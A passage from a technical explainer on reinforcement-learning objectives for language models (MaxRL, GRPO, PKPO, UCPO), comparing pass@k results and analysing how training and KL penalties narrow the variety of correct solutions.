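The gap is surprisingly large given how mild the reweighting is. With four rollouts, MaxRL's weight ranges only from 3 on the hardest mazes to 1 on the easiest, while RLOO's is always 1. Step size may explain some of the gap. Zheng points out that changing the weight also changes the length of the update, so at one fixed learning rate an objective can look better only because its steps are bigger. The maze runs all used the same learning rate. An optimiser that rescales its steps, such as Adam, would remove much of a constant difference in length, but not a difference that shifts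 during training.

Bigger steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation. For RLOO and GRPO, pass@k was hardly above pass@1 at the end of training, even for large k. A model that failed a maze once usually failed it every time, and a problem on which every rollout fails provides no update. These runs seem to have stopped learning rather than slowed down. The MaxRL models still had a substantial gap between pass@1 and pass@k, so they occasionally solved mazes they usually failed and could learn from those successes.

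Noise can also disrupt MaxRL training. Runs with as few as four rollouts per maze could collapse when each step covered fewer mazes, so the developers used large batches.

### Fifty passes through one small dataset

New problems are not always available, so another experiment repeated a fixed set many times. The developers trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a language model with 360 million parameters, on the GSM8K collection of school mathematics problems for up to 50 epochs, with 128 rollouts per problem. They tested it on a corrected version of the GSM8K test set.

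RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first and reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL overtook them at around epoch 30 and was still improving when training ended. For a short run, GRPO would have been the better choice here. A slow start makes sense for an objective that puts much of its weight on problems that yield little improvement at first.

The larger difference was in pass@k. As training went on, RLOO and GRPO fell far below the starting model's pass@k, while MaxRL stayed above it for much of the run. The pass rates on individual training problems may explain this difference. Under RLOO and GRPO, they clustered at 0% and 100%. Under MaxRL, they stayed spread over the whole range, and more problems had at least one success per group.

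When only the number of rollouts, N, was varied, performance rose steadily with N, most of all at large k. The final model trained with 128 rollouts was almost 30% ahead of the REINFORCE version at pass@2048.

### Larger language models and the twentyfold figure

The largest runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, two openly available language models, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 1,000 steps, with 256 problems per step and only 16 rollouts per problem. The developers compared GRPO and MaxRL on four benchmarks with each model, making eight comparisons in total.

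MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. At larger k, MaxRL beat both the base model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of the eight comparisons, while GRPO often fell below the base model. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k. The project page for *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives a range of 7.9 to 19.2 for the 4B model alone, so the smallest ratios came from the 1.7B model. On four further benchmarks, the ratio reached 20.5.

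These figures cover only the use of the trained model, not its training, and they count samples rather than computation. MaxRL's models generated longer chains of reasoning, so each sample took more computation. The plain-language summary of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* claims the same accuracy "with far less computation". This is probably true for the larger ratios, but it overstates the saving.

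More importantly, the saving requires a perfect verifier at the time of use. A user who receives 1,000 answers needs a way to find the right one. Programmers can use a good test suite, and mathematicians can work in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Someone with an ordinary mathematics question usually has no such verifier.

Without a verifier, one option is to sample many answers and take the most common. The developers tested this on the 4B model, with 4,096 samples per problem on the first two benchmarks below and 2,048 on the others:

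| Benchmark | Base model | After GRPO | After MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| BeyondAIME | 7.0% | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| MATH-500 | 69.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Minerva | 18.8% | 27.2% | 28.7% |

MaxRL is ahead on every benchmark, but its margins over GRPO are small except on BeyondAIME. On AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, the difference is one question.

Given 4,096 attempts at each AIME 2025 question, the base and GRPO-trained 4B models each solved 23 questions at least once. The MaxRL-trained model solved 27, including every question that either of the others solved and three that neither did. This suggests that MaxRL can produce abilities beyond those of the base model.

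Three questions are weak evidence for that. The MaxRL model produced 15 correct attempts on them, an average of five per question. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would be right about four times in 4,096 attempts at a question. A count of zero also doesn't mean that the base model can't solve a question. If its success rate were one in 5,000, it would still fail all 4,096 attempts about 44% of the time.

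As further evidence, the developers report that the base model assigns much lower probability per token to these 15 solutions than to 15 of its own wrong attempts. But any model tends to assign higher probability to its own writing than to another model's, so MaxRL solutions to questions that both models can solve would have been a better comparison.

### Training for pass@k directly

If the goal is a high pass@k, one can maximise it directly. In 2025, Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis, and separately Chen and colleagues, published ways to estimate the gradient of pass@k for a chosen k. One could build MaxRL's objective term by term from such estimates, but averaging over successes is simpler.

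The two kinds of objective give similar weights to hard problems but different weights to easier ones. At a pass rate of 0.01, training for pass@16 gives a weight of 13.8, and the likelihood series with sixteen terms gives 14.9. At a pass rate of 0.5, the likelihood weight is still 2, but the pass@16 weight has dropped to about 0.0005 because sixteen attempts almost never all fail. Training for pass@16 therefore does little to improve the model on a problem it already solves half the time, even though a user who makes only one attempt would still see it fail half the time.

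MaxRL's developers compared it with PKPO, Walder and Karkhanis's algorithm, set to maximise pass@16. The maze runs in this comparison had 20,000 steps, with 32 mazes per step, and all runs used 128 rollouts per problem. The table also includes GRPO with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output.

| Method | Mazes: pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | GSM8K: pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
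| GRPO | 39.6% | 41.3% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2% | 51.7% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| PKPO, k = 16 | 74.5% | 76.7% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 53.6% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 60.3% | 83.4% |

PKPO did much better than GRPO at large k on both tasks, which supports the general case for giving hard problems more weight. But MaxRL beat PKPO even at pass@16, the metric PKPO was maximising. RLOO, which maximises pass@1, also ended below MaxRL on that metric. Evidently, the best objective for a training run of limited length is not always the metric itself.

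The developers suspect that a mixture of many pass@k terms makes better use of the available successes, but they leave the question open. Another possible reason is that all the problems share one set of parameters, so practice on half-solved mazes, which PKPO largely gives up, may help with the unsolved ones.

On the 4B language model, the developers ran PKPO with k set to 4, 8 and 16. MaxRL did about as well or better on all four benchmarks. The gaps were clearest on the two harder ones, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME.

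They also tested a variant of the medium-difficulty filter that Bae and colleagues favour. This variant kept every problem and multiplied each one's centred rewards by p(1 - p), estimated from the group. MaxRL clearly beat it on every task, but the result is only weak evidence about the original method, which replaces the problems it removes with others of the right difficulty.

MaxRL's developers ran all these comparisons themselves, mostly with the same training settings for every method. Methods that needed different settings would have been at a disadvantage.

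Pass@k also assumes that the k attempts are independent, but a model can often see that an attempt failed and build on it. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) trains models for this case, giving them up to K successive attempts and telling them after each one whether it passed. If each attempt earns its own 1 or 0, training puts too much emphasis on the early attempts, because a first attempt that succeeds adds little when a later one would have succeeded anyway. The paper corrects this by multiplying each attempt's weight by the estimated probability that all the later attempts would fail. On a mathematics dataset with two attempts per problem, this gave the highest rate of eventual success, mainly because the second attempts got better. The uncorrected version improved first attempts more.

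### Beyond the logarithm

Zheng's RL2ML, from May 2026, generalises the 1/p weight to a family of objectives whose weight approaches 1/p^γ as the number of rollouts, N, grows, where the developer chooses γ. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and setting it to 1 gives MaxRL. Values above 1 favour hard problems even more than maximising likelihood does. For each γ and N, Zheng derives a formula for the advantages that yields the intended objective exactly.

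The family also makes it easier to see what MaxRL does with a single group. In each case the update is the average gradient over the successful rollouts, multiplied by a strength that depends on how many passed. With sixteen rollouts the strengths are:

| Method | 1 passes | 8 pass | 16 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0, REINFORCE | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1 |
| γ = 1, MaxRL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 2 | 8.5 | 1.9 | 1 |

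REINFORCE shrinks the update when successes are rare, while MaxRL keeps it at full strength. With γ = 2, a single lucky success has 8.5 times the influence of a group in which every rollout succeeded. The noise from differences between successful rollouts grows with the square of the update's strength, so for a single success it is about 72 times as large as under MaxRL.

MaxRL is therefore at a boundary within the family, but Zheng sees no reason why the best value of γ should be exactly there. He proposes adjusting γ during training by applying his one-step criterion to recent success counts and subtracting a penalty for noise. Without training runs, it's hard to know whether this would beat a fixed γ of 1. The method could also miss slow gains like those that put MaxRL ahead on GSM8K after 30 epochs.

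### Where the case for the logarithm weakens

MaxRL's derivation assumes a binary reward, but many real training runs add terms for length, format or language. An extension replaces log p with the logarithm of the expected reward, which works for any non-negative reward and keeps the same advantage formula. In the developers' tests on mazes where shorter routes earned more, it beat GRPO on both the average reward and the best of 32 attempts.

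Because the extension divides by the mean reward, adding a constant to every reward changes the advantages, a drawback that GRPO doesn't have. If every rollout in the group of four earned an extra 0.1 for correct formatting, the advantages of +3 and -1 would shrink to about +2.1 and -0.7, even though the bonus doesn't distinguish between the rollouts.

All the experiments were also on-policy, meaning each update used only rollouts from the current model. Large training systems often reuse rollouts or use ones generated a few updates earlier, then correct for the mismatch. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* leaves that case to future work, along with tasks that take several rounds of interaction. Problems with wrong reference answers look very hard, so a method that favours hard problems may give them extra weight too.

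Whether likelihood is the principled objective depends on the task. A likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to observed data. A labelled image has one observed label, and a mathematics problem has one reference answer, even if it can be written in several ways, so in both cases log p is an ordinary log-likelihood. A maze with several valid routes or a programming task with many correct programs has no single observed answer. For these tasks, p is the total probability of all acceptable outputs, and calling log p a log-likelihood treats "the attempt passed" as the observed data.

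The usual statistical arguments for maximum likelihood concern recovering the distribution that produced the data. Suppose people label a certain kind of blurry image "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Maximising the log-likelihood leads a classifier to assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while maximising the expected reward leads it to answer "cat" every time. If each problem has a fixed set of correct answers, there are no such proportions to recover, and both objectives are highest when the pass rate is 1. The case for the logarithm then rests on how it divides training effort among problems and on its good experimental results.

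The logarithm also does not reward variety among correct solutions. Like pass@k, it depends only on p for each problem, so MaxRL does no more than REINFORCE to determine which correct solutions the model produces.

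## Which of several correct solutions training favours

Any objective that depends only on the pass rate, including MaxRL's logarithm, does not depend on how a policy divides its probability among correct solutions. A policy can reach a pass rate of 1 whether it uses one of them or all of them.

Among correct solutions, those that the model was already most likely to produce usually gain the most probability from training. The update rule, the sampling and the base model all contribute to this.

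### Short programs that happen to work

In *From Language to Programs* (2017), Guu, Pasupat and colleagues described this tendency years before the term RLVR existed. They trained a small network to turn instructions into programs. In one example, the man in the yellow hat has to move to the left of the woman in blue, and the verifier checks only whether everyone ends up in the right place. The correct program finds the man by his hat and his destination by the woman's blue shirt. A shorter program moves whoever is wearing a red shirt to position 1. It gives the same result in this scene but teaches the network that "yellow hat" means "red shirt". Guu and colleagues call such programs spurious. They found at least 1,600 passing programs per example on average, almost all of them spurious.

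Short programs start out more likely because an untrained network picks each token more or less at random, so every extra token lowers a program's probability. In the paper's illustration, the spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one. Even an exact gradient, computed over every program, would give about 99% of its upward push to the spurious program and 1% to the correct one, although both earn a reward of 1. The network also tends to find the more likely program first, which widens the gap.

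Switching from the expected reward to the log-likelihood gives every example the same total push, but the split within the example is still about 100:1. Guu and colleagues proposed a "meritocratic" update, which raises each successful program's probability to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing up the push. A power of 1 leaves the ratio unchanged, a power of 0.25 reduces it to about 3:1, and a power of 0 weights all successful programs equally. They also added some randomness to the search for programs, since a program that the search never finds can't receive any push.

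The table gives the percentage of test cases that the network got right after five instructions, in three domains:

| Power | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log-likelihood) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| 0 (equal weights) | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Equal weighting helped a lot in Scene, where a program can identify people by shirt, hat or position, but it hurt in Tangrams, where position is the only way to identify an object and there are probably fewer ways to be right by accident. Guu and colleagues suggest that equal weights are most useful early in training, when the network's own preferences are unreliable, and that the power could then rise towards 1.

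The spurious programs also affected what the network learned. On one training example, the standard likelihood method put 89% of its probability on a spurious program that identified the person by position. At test time, the network trained with that method referred to people only by position, while the one trained with the new method also used their shirts and hats.

Guu and colleagues also describe an opposing effect. If many examples mention a yellow hat, the correct reading works in all of them, while the spurious programs follow no consistent pattern. When training averages over examples, the updates from the spurious programs may partly cancel out. Training can therefore favour a solution that works across many problems over one that is more likely on a single problem.

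### Two routes through one maze

A small example shows how far the pull can go on a single problem. Its figures are an original calculation, not a published result.

Suppose a policy chooses between three complete attempts at a maze. It takes the left route with probability 0.20, the right route with probability 0.05 and a failing route with probability 0.75. The left and right routes both reach the goal, so the pass rate p is 0.25. The policy is a softmax, so each attempt has a score θ, called a logit, and its probability is e^θ/Z, where Z is the sum of e^θ over all three attempts. Training adjusts the logits by exact gradient ascent on p, with no sampling noise.

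Write p1 for the probability of the left route and p2 for that of the right. The slope of p with respect to the left route's logit is p1(1 - p), and for the right route it is p2(1 - p). The left logit therefore starts out rising four times as fast as the right one. Equal rises would have preserved the 4:1 ratio, because the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Instead,

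rate of change of log(p1/p2) = (p1 - p2)(1 - p)

which is positive whenever the left route is ahead.

We can find the whole path without simulating it. The rate of change of e^(-θ1) is -e^(-θ1) p1(1 - p). Since p1 is e^(θ1)/Z, this equals -(1 - p)/Z, and the same expression holds for θ2. So e^(-θ1) - e^(-θ2) stays constant throughout training. The sum of all the logits stays constant too, and together these two facts determine the ratio at every pass rate:

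| Pass rate | Left route | Right route | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (start) | 0.200 | 0.050 | 4:1 |
| 0.50 | 0.430 | 0.070 | 6:1 |
| 0.90 | 0.847 | 0.053 | 16:1 |
| 0.99 | 0.971 | 0.019 | 51:1 |
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 160:1 |

The right-hand route becomes more likely at first, because both correct routes take probability from the wrong one. Its probability later falls, and by the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time, it is lower than before training, even though the route works every time.

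The 51:1 ratio depends on the set-up. If fifteen different wrong routes share the 0.75 equally, the ratio at 99% success is about 750:1. The downward push is then spread over more wrong routes, so the logits of the correct routes must rise further to reach the same pass rate.

Optimising a different function of the pass rate wouldn't change which correct solution training favours here. It would only multiply every logit's rate of change by the same weight w(p), so on this one problem REINFORCE, GRPO and MaxRL follow the same path on average, at different speeds.

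A language model doesn't have a separate logit for every rollout. Its rollouts share parameters and often their opening tokens, so reinforcing one correct solution can also make another more likely. The example describes how training affects solutions that compete directly, such as two that differ from the first step.

### Sampling and the unlucky solution

Real training estimates the gradient from N rollouts. In a group of sixteen, a solution with probability 0.05 appears at least once 56% of the time, one with probability 0.01 appears 15% of the time, and one with probability 0.001 appears 1.6% of the time. If a correct solution is missing from a group that contains both passes and failures, its logit in the softmax example does not change, while the logits of the sampled correct solutions rise. Solutions much rarer than 1/N therefore become less likely relative to the sampled correct ones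 in nearly every update.

On average, the drift is the same as with the exact gradient, because a rare solution gets a full-sized update whenever it is sampled. Sampling also adds chance, which matters most when two solutions are equally likely. Exact gradient ascent would keep them equally likely, but with sampling, one eventually turns up more often than the other, and the drift then increases its lead.

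Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tested this with a softmax policy over 20 outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using five random seeds for each of three starting points. When the starting probabilities of the correct outputs were in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. The same happened with a more even ratio of 1.5:1.2:1. When all three started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied. One output dominated in three runs, and the other two dominated in one run each.

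The collapse was almost total. From the mild start, the entropy of the distribution over correct outputs (a measure of how spread out it is) ended at 32% of its maximum, about the same as for a split of 92%, 4% and 4%. From the 4:2:1 start, it ended at 16%. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so someone watching only the pass rate would have missed the collapse.

Lochab and colleagues also prove that the expected change in the log-ratio is proportional to p1 - p2, as in the maze example, but they assume that the advantage of a correct rollout stays fixed. That advantage shrinks as the model improves. With GRPO and large groups it is √((1 - p)/p), where p is the pass rate, so it falls from 1.73 at p = 0.25 to 0.10 at p = 0.99. The paper's conclusion that the solutions diverge at an accelerating rate therefore doesn't hold in general. Once every rollout in a group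 passes, the advantages are all zero and the problem stops contributing to the concentration.

The paper also calls the loss of rare solutions irreversible. "Unlikely to reverse" would be more accurate, since a rare solution can still be sampled and reinforced. But training tends to make it rarer, and chances to reinforce it become scarce as the groups become uniformly correct.

### What a KL penalty would select

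Some training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write a(z) for the base model's probability of rollout z. The KL divergence of a policy π from the base model is

KL(π ‖ a) = Σ π(z) log(π(z) / a(z))

and the objective becomes p - β KL(π ‖ a), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this objective selects when the reward is binary.

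If the policy could be any distribution, the optimum would multiply the base model's probability for every correct rollout by e^(1/β) and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Because the factor is the same for every correct rollout, the ratios between them don't change. In the maze example, a β of about 0.18 gives a pass rate of 0.99, with 0.79 on the left route and 0.20 on the right. The ratio is still 4:1, whereas plain gradient ascent reached 51:1 at the same pass rate.

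As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the base model's distribution restricted to correct rollouts. In the maze it has 0.80 on the left and 0.20 on the right. Among all policies that never fail, it is the closest to the base model, and the proof is short. If q is any such policy and A is the base model's pass rate, then

KL(q ‖ a) = KL(q ‖ filtered model) + log(1/A).

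The last term is the same for every q, and the KL divergence on the right is zero only when q is the filtered model.

A KL penalty thus breaks the tie between correct solutions, but only weakly. The filtered model has a divergence of 1.39 from the base model, and a policy that always goes left has 1.61. With β at 0.01, this difference changes the objective by about 0.002. The policy that always goes left would score higher on the objective if it were right a quarter of a percentage point more often than the more varied filtered model.

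The penalty also affects how often the model ends up solving each problem. Dymetman calculates that a target pass rate of 0.9 requires a β of 0.23 if the base model's pass rate is 0.1, and 0.45 if it is 0.5. The same formula shows that using one β for a whole collection of problems limits the final pass rate most on those the base model rarely solves. With β at 0.23, the optimal pass rate is about 0.99 for a problem that starts at 0.5, but only about 0.07 for one that starts at 0.001.

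### Proportional gains keep the ratios

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same optimum to explain why training reduces variety. It proves that each correct rollout gains probability in proportion to its base-model probability, and calls this a reinforcement bias that sharpens the distribution.

Proportional gains can't reduce the variety among correct solutions on their own. In the maze, the optimum with a KL penalty raises the left route by 0.59 and the right route by 0.15. The left route gains four times as much, but it also started with four times as much, so the ratio is the same before and after. What does change is the balance between correct and incorrect rollouts. (In the example that reached 51:1, it was the logits that rose in proportion to the probabilities, and this does change the ratio.)

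The other half of Gai and colleagues' account, which they call selection bias, does explain a loss of variety. In their model, training rewards only the correct rollouts that were sampled from the base model. Rollouts to which the base model gives high probability are more likely to be sampled, and a correct rollout that isn't sampled is treated like a wrong one. This is a one-round version of what happens to rare solutions when the groups are small.

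### When the model cannot represent the ideal

Dymetman argues that because a real network can't represent every distribution, training can reverse the KL penalty's mild preference for variety. To match the filtered model, the network has to get the proportions right at every point where correct answers diverge, which is harder than learning to make each next token of one correct answer likely. With a weak penalty, a small gain in the pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety, so training may concentrate on the few answers that the model can produce reliably. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

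His illustration uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 are correct. The policy's choice of third symbol can depend only on the second. With β at 0.2, the policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. With β at 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model puts about 49% of its probability on the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

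The limits of the model explain only part of this. To be right every time, the policy needs each second symbol to imply a single first symbol, so it must drop at least six of the nine sequences. The policy of this kind that best covers the filtered model, meaning the one that minimises KL(filtered model ‖ π), is right only about 39% of the time, barely better than the base model's 35%.

The objective doesn't explain why the policy fell from three sequences to one. The policy could have produced only 000, 111 and 222, in the base model's proportions, and been right every time. That policy is closer to the base model than one that always produces 000, so it scores higher on the objective Dymetman was maximising, and gradient ascent must have missed it. Dymetman reports that a model able to represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution trained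 with a stronger penalty reduced the collapse substantially, so the result depends on the path of training as well as on the objective.

Training cannot directly minimise the divergence from the filtered model, KL(π ‖ filtered model), because it is infinite for any ordinary language model. Such a model gives at least some probability to wrong answers, and the filtered model gives them none. The reverse divergence, KL(filtered model ‖ π), is usable, and minimising it amounts to imitating correct samples from the base model. It penalises a policy for missing correct answers, but as the toy example shows, the penalty for giving many wrong ones can be small. Dymetman describes work with Kruszewski and colleagues on objectives between these two, which trade precision against coverage.

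Many recent training runs, including those by Lochab and colleagues, have no KL penalty. Without it, nothing in the objective favours the filtered model.

### The pull towards the base model

Even without an explicit KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a binary reward and no such penalty. At equal performance on a new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of its earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task.

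They attribute the difference to where the examples come from. Reinforcement learning reinforces the model's own successes, so it moves the model towards solutions it already found fairly likely. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever solutions somebody supplied, which it may have found very unlikely. In a small image experiment, they built supervised labels that were correct and as close as possible to the base model's distribution. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so closeness to the base model seems to matter more than the algorithm.

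The maze example mostly fits this picture. At a pass rate of 0.99, the policy trained by plain gradient ascent has a KL divergence of 1.47 from the base model. The smallest possible divergence at that pass rate is 1.32, and a policy that succeeded only by the right-hand route would have a divergence of 2.91. Training therefore ended near the solution closest to the base model, but it put more probability on the base model's most likely route than that solution does. A model can stay close to the base model overall while losing most of its variety on a particular problem.

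### Two ways to protect rare solutions

Lochab and colleagues propose Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which keeps GRPO's total push on the correct rollouts in a group but divides it differently. It splits a fraction 1 - τ of the push equally among the correct rollouts, and the remaining fraction τ in inverse proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a group has two correct rollouts, one four times as likely as the other. With τ at 0.2, the value Lochab and colleagues use for their smallest model, the rarer rollout gets 56% of the push instead of 50%.

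In the test with 20 outputs, UCPO kept the three correct outputs close to equally likely, with nearly all of the probability still on them. An entropy bonus, which rewards spread over all outputs, also kept the correct ones balanced but left more probability on wrong ones. Some always remains there, because the optimum under an entropy bonus of strength τ gives each wrong output e^(-1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. With τ at 0.2, the 17 wrong outputs get only about 4% in total, but a language model has far more possible wrong outputs, so their total share could be much larger.

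Lochab and colleagues then trained three language models on 10,000 competition mathematics problems. These are the averages over five benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO pass@1 | UCPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | UCPO pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

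Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Pass@1 hardly changed on the two larger models but fell by 2 points on the smallest. The largest single gain, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four questions out of thirty. Another method, which adds an entropy-based bonus to the advantages, reached 83.1% at pass@64 on the distilled 7B model, almost the same as UCPO.

Pass@64 is only indirect evidence of variety, because shifting probability between correct solutions to a problem can't change it. If UCPO raises pass@64, it must be raising the pass rate on problems the model would otherwise almost never solve, perhaps because methods UCPO preserved on the training problems help on new ones. Lochab and colleagues measured variety more directly, as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that don't appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. The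 average was 0.215 for UCPO and 0.182 for GRPO. With the entropy bonus it fell to 0.154, so making the output more random overall didn't make correct solutions more varied.

Gai and colleagues treat correct and incorrect rollouts differently. Their method, differential smoothing, changes each advantage in proportion to the rollout's log-probability:

correct rollout: advantage - γ₊ log π(z)

incorrect rollout: advantage + γ₋ log π(z)

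Log-probabilities are negative, so correct rollouts get a bonus and incorrect ones a further penalty, and both are larger for unlikely rollouts. The bonus promotes rare solutions, and the penalty discourages the model from spreading probability over many different mistakes. With a γ₊ of 0.03, a correct rollout with a log-probability of -50 gets 1.5 added to its advantage, which is more than the advantage of 1 that GRPO gives it when half the rollouts in the group pass.

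The method beat GRPO by about 4% at every k on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. On mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 improved by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. Changing the advantages of only the correct or only the incorrect answers worked less well than changing both.

These results are reasonable evidence that the loss of variety can be avoided, and that avoiding it doesn't always reduce accuracy. The two papers' numbers aren't comparable, though, because the models, training data and sampling settings differ. Both methods also depend on the probability of the exact text. Two correct solutions can use the same approach in different words, and extra tokens lower a solution's probability whatever its approach. Giving rare text more weight in training may therefore encourage unusual wording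 or extra length as well as new ideas.

### From rare solutions to rare strategies

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) groups rollouts into strategies by how training updates affect them, instead of treating each text as a separate solution. Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if updates on the remaining rollouts affect both in nearly the same way. Among correct solutions to MATH-500 problems, rollouts that used the same recognisable method were much more strongly linked in this sense than rollouts that used different methods.

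In the maze example, success rose while variety fell. In a more dramatic failure, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. This happened in experiments with models from two families, Qwen and Phi, and with five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Their explanation rests on two theorems. The first is that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and rollout length, GRPO and two related algorithms will very probably concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on a single strategy. The second is that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to keep its accuracy on a varied set of questions. They argue that training eventually pushes the model below this minimum. The theorems do not connect straightforwardly, because a model could settle on one strategy for each question and still use many strategies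 across a benchmark.

A third theorem in the paper shows that a fixed penalty can't always prevent the concentration. This is compatible with Dymetman's result that the ideal optimum keeps the base model's ratios, because Huang and colleagues assume that one strategy earns more reward than the next best, by a margin that is large compared with the strength of the penalty. The theorem doesn't apply to two strategies that always succeed, since they earn the same reward. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%, the more reliable one earns more reward on average, and training is meant to move the model towards it.

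One remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model short descriptions of different methods for each training question and stops any one method from dominating the updates. Its reported gains over strong baselines reach 13.4 percentage points on the Qwen models and 11.5 on the Phi models. On the AIME 2026 benchmark, however, all the baselines eventually collapsed. Any gain measured after a collapse is partly due to Mesh Learning staying stable, and stopping the baseline runs earlier might also have avoided the collapse.

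### When concentration matters

Favouring one correct solution over others often does no harm. Someone who wants one way through a maze, or the value of an integral, loses nothing if the model always uses the same sound method. A consistent style may even make the work easier to check.

Concentrating probability on solutions that are already likely is a problem when the verifier accepts solutions that differ in ways it doesn't measure. In Guu and colleagues' task, the most likely program that passed was often based on a misreading of the instruction, and training that favoured likely solutions reinforced the mistake.

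It is also a problem when conditions change. If somebody blocked the left route in the maze, the policy that reached a ratio of 51:1 would succeed about 2% of the time until it had learned again. The optimum with the KL penalty would succeed 20% of the time, and a policy that divided its successes equally would manage 49.5%. Lochab and colleagues prove more generally that if an opponent may disable a fixed number of correct solutions, an equal division keeps the most probability on the remaining ones in the worst case. If one route is much less likely to be blocked than the other, though, favouring it makes sense.

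Variety is worth more on some tasks than on others. Gai and colleagues estimated how many different correct solutions the problems in four tasks have, and measured how an entropy bonus changed pass@8:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | -9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | -6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
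| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus helped on tasks with many solutions and hurt on tasks with few. Four tasks aren't enough to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because random variation on a problem with one solution mostly produces wrong answers.

Developers who want variety still have to decide what kind. The filtered model keeps the base model's proportions, including undesirable ones, so a spurious program that starts out 100 times as likely as the correct one stays 100 times as likely. Dividing probability equally between solutions removes that advantage, but the result depends on what counts as a separate solution. If every correct text counts, the policy will nearly always write long-winded proofs, because there are far more of them than concise ones. Dividing probability equally between methods avoids this, but someone then has to decide when two solutions use the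 same method, which a right-or-wrong check can't determine.

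## New abilities or a reweighting of old ones

A policy gradient can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it. Training might therefore only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, or it might also teach the model to solve new ones. Researchers disagree about which happens, partly because they mean different things by "could already solve".

### What a group of sixteen rollouts can find

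The chance that a whole group fails, (1 - p)^N, rises quickly as the pass rate falls:

| Pass rate | 16 rollouts | 128 rollouts | 1,024 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 28% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 88% | 36% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 98.7% | 90% |

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so training may have to return to a hard problem many times. At a pass rate of 0.001, it takes about 43 groups of sixteen attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, but the MaxRL maze runs visited each maze only about twice.

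The problem's pass rate can still change, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem and training on one affects its performance on others. Benchmark questions are normally kept out of the training set, so any improvement on them comes from practice on other problems.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, independently. Its pass rate is about 0.1%, so a group of sixteen attempts will almost never contain a success. A two-step problem of the same kind has a pass rate of 25%, which is easy to learn from. If practice on two-step problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the pass rate on the ten-step problem rises to about 60%, even if the model never solved a ten-step problem during training.

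In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented text-transforming functions with meaningless names, which the base model could not have seen before, and used supervised training to teach it each function. After reinforcement learning on combinations of functions, the model could also solve longer combinations than any it had practised. Supervised training on the same combinations did not have this effect. Besides the reward, the researchers gave the model the component skills, and problems short enough for it to solve some by chance.

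### Base models that catch up

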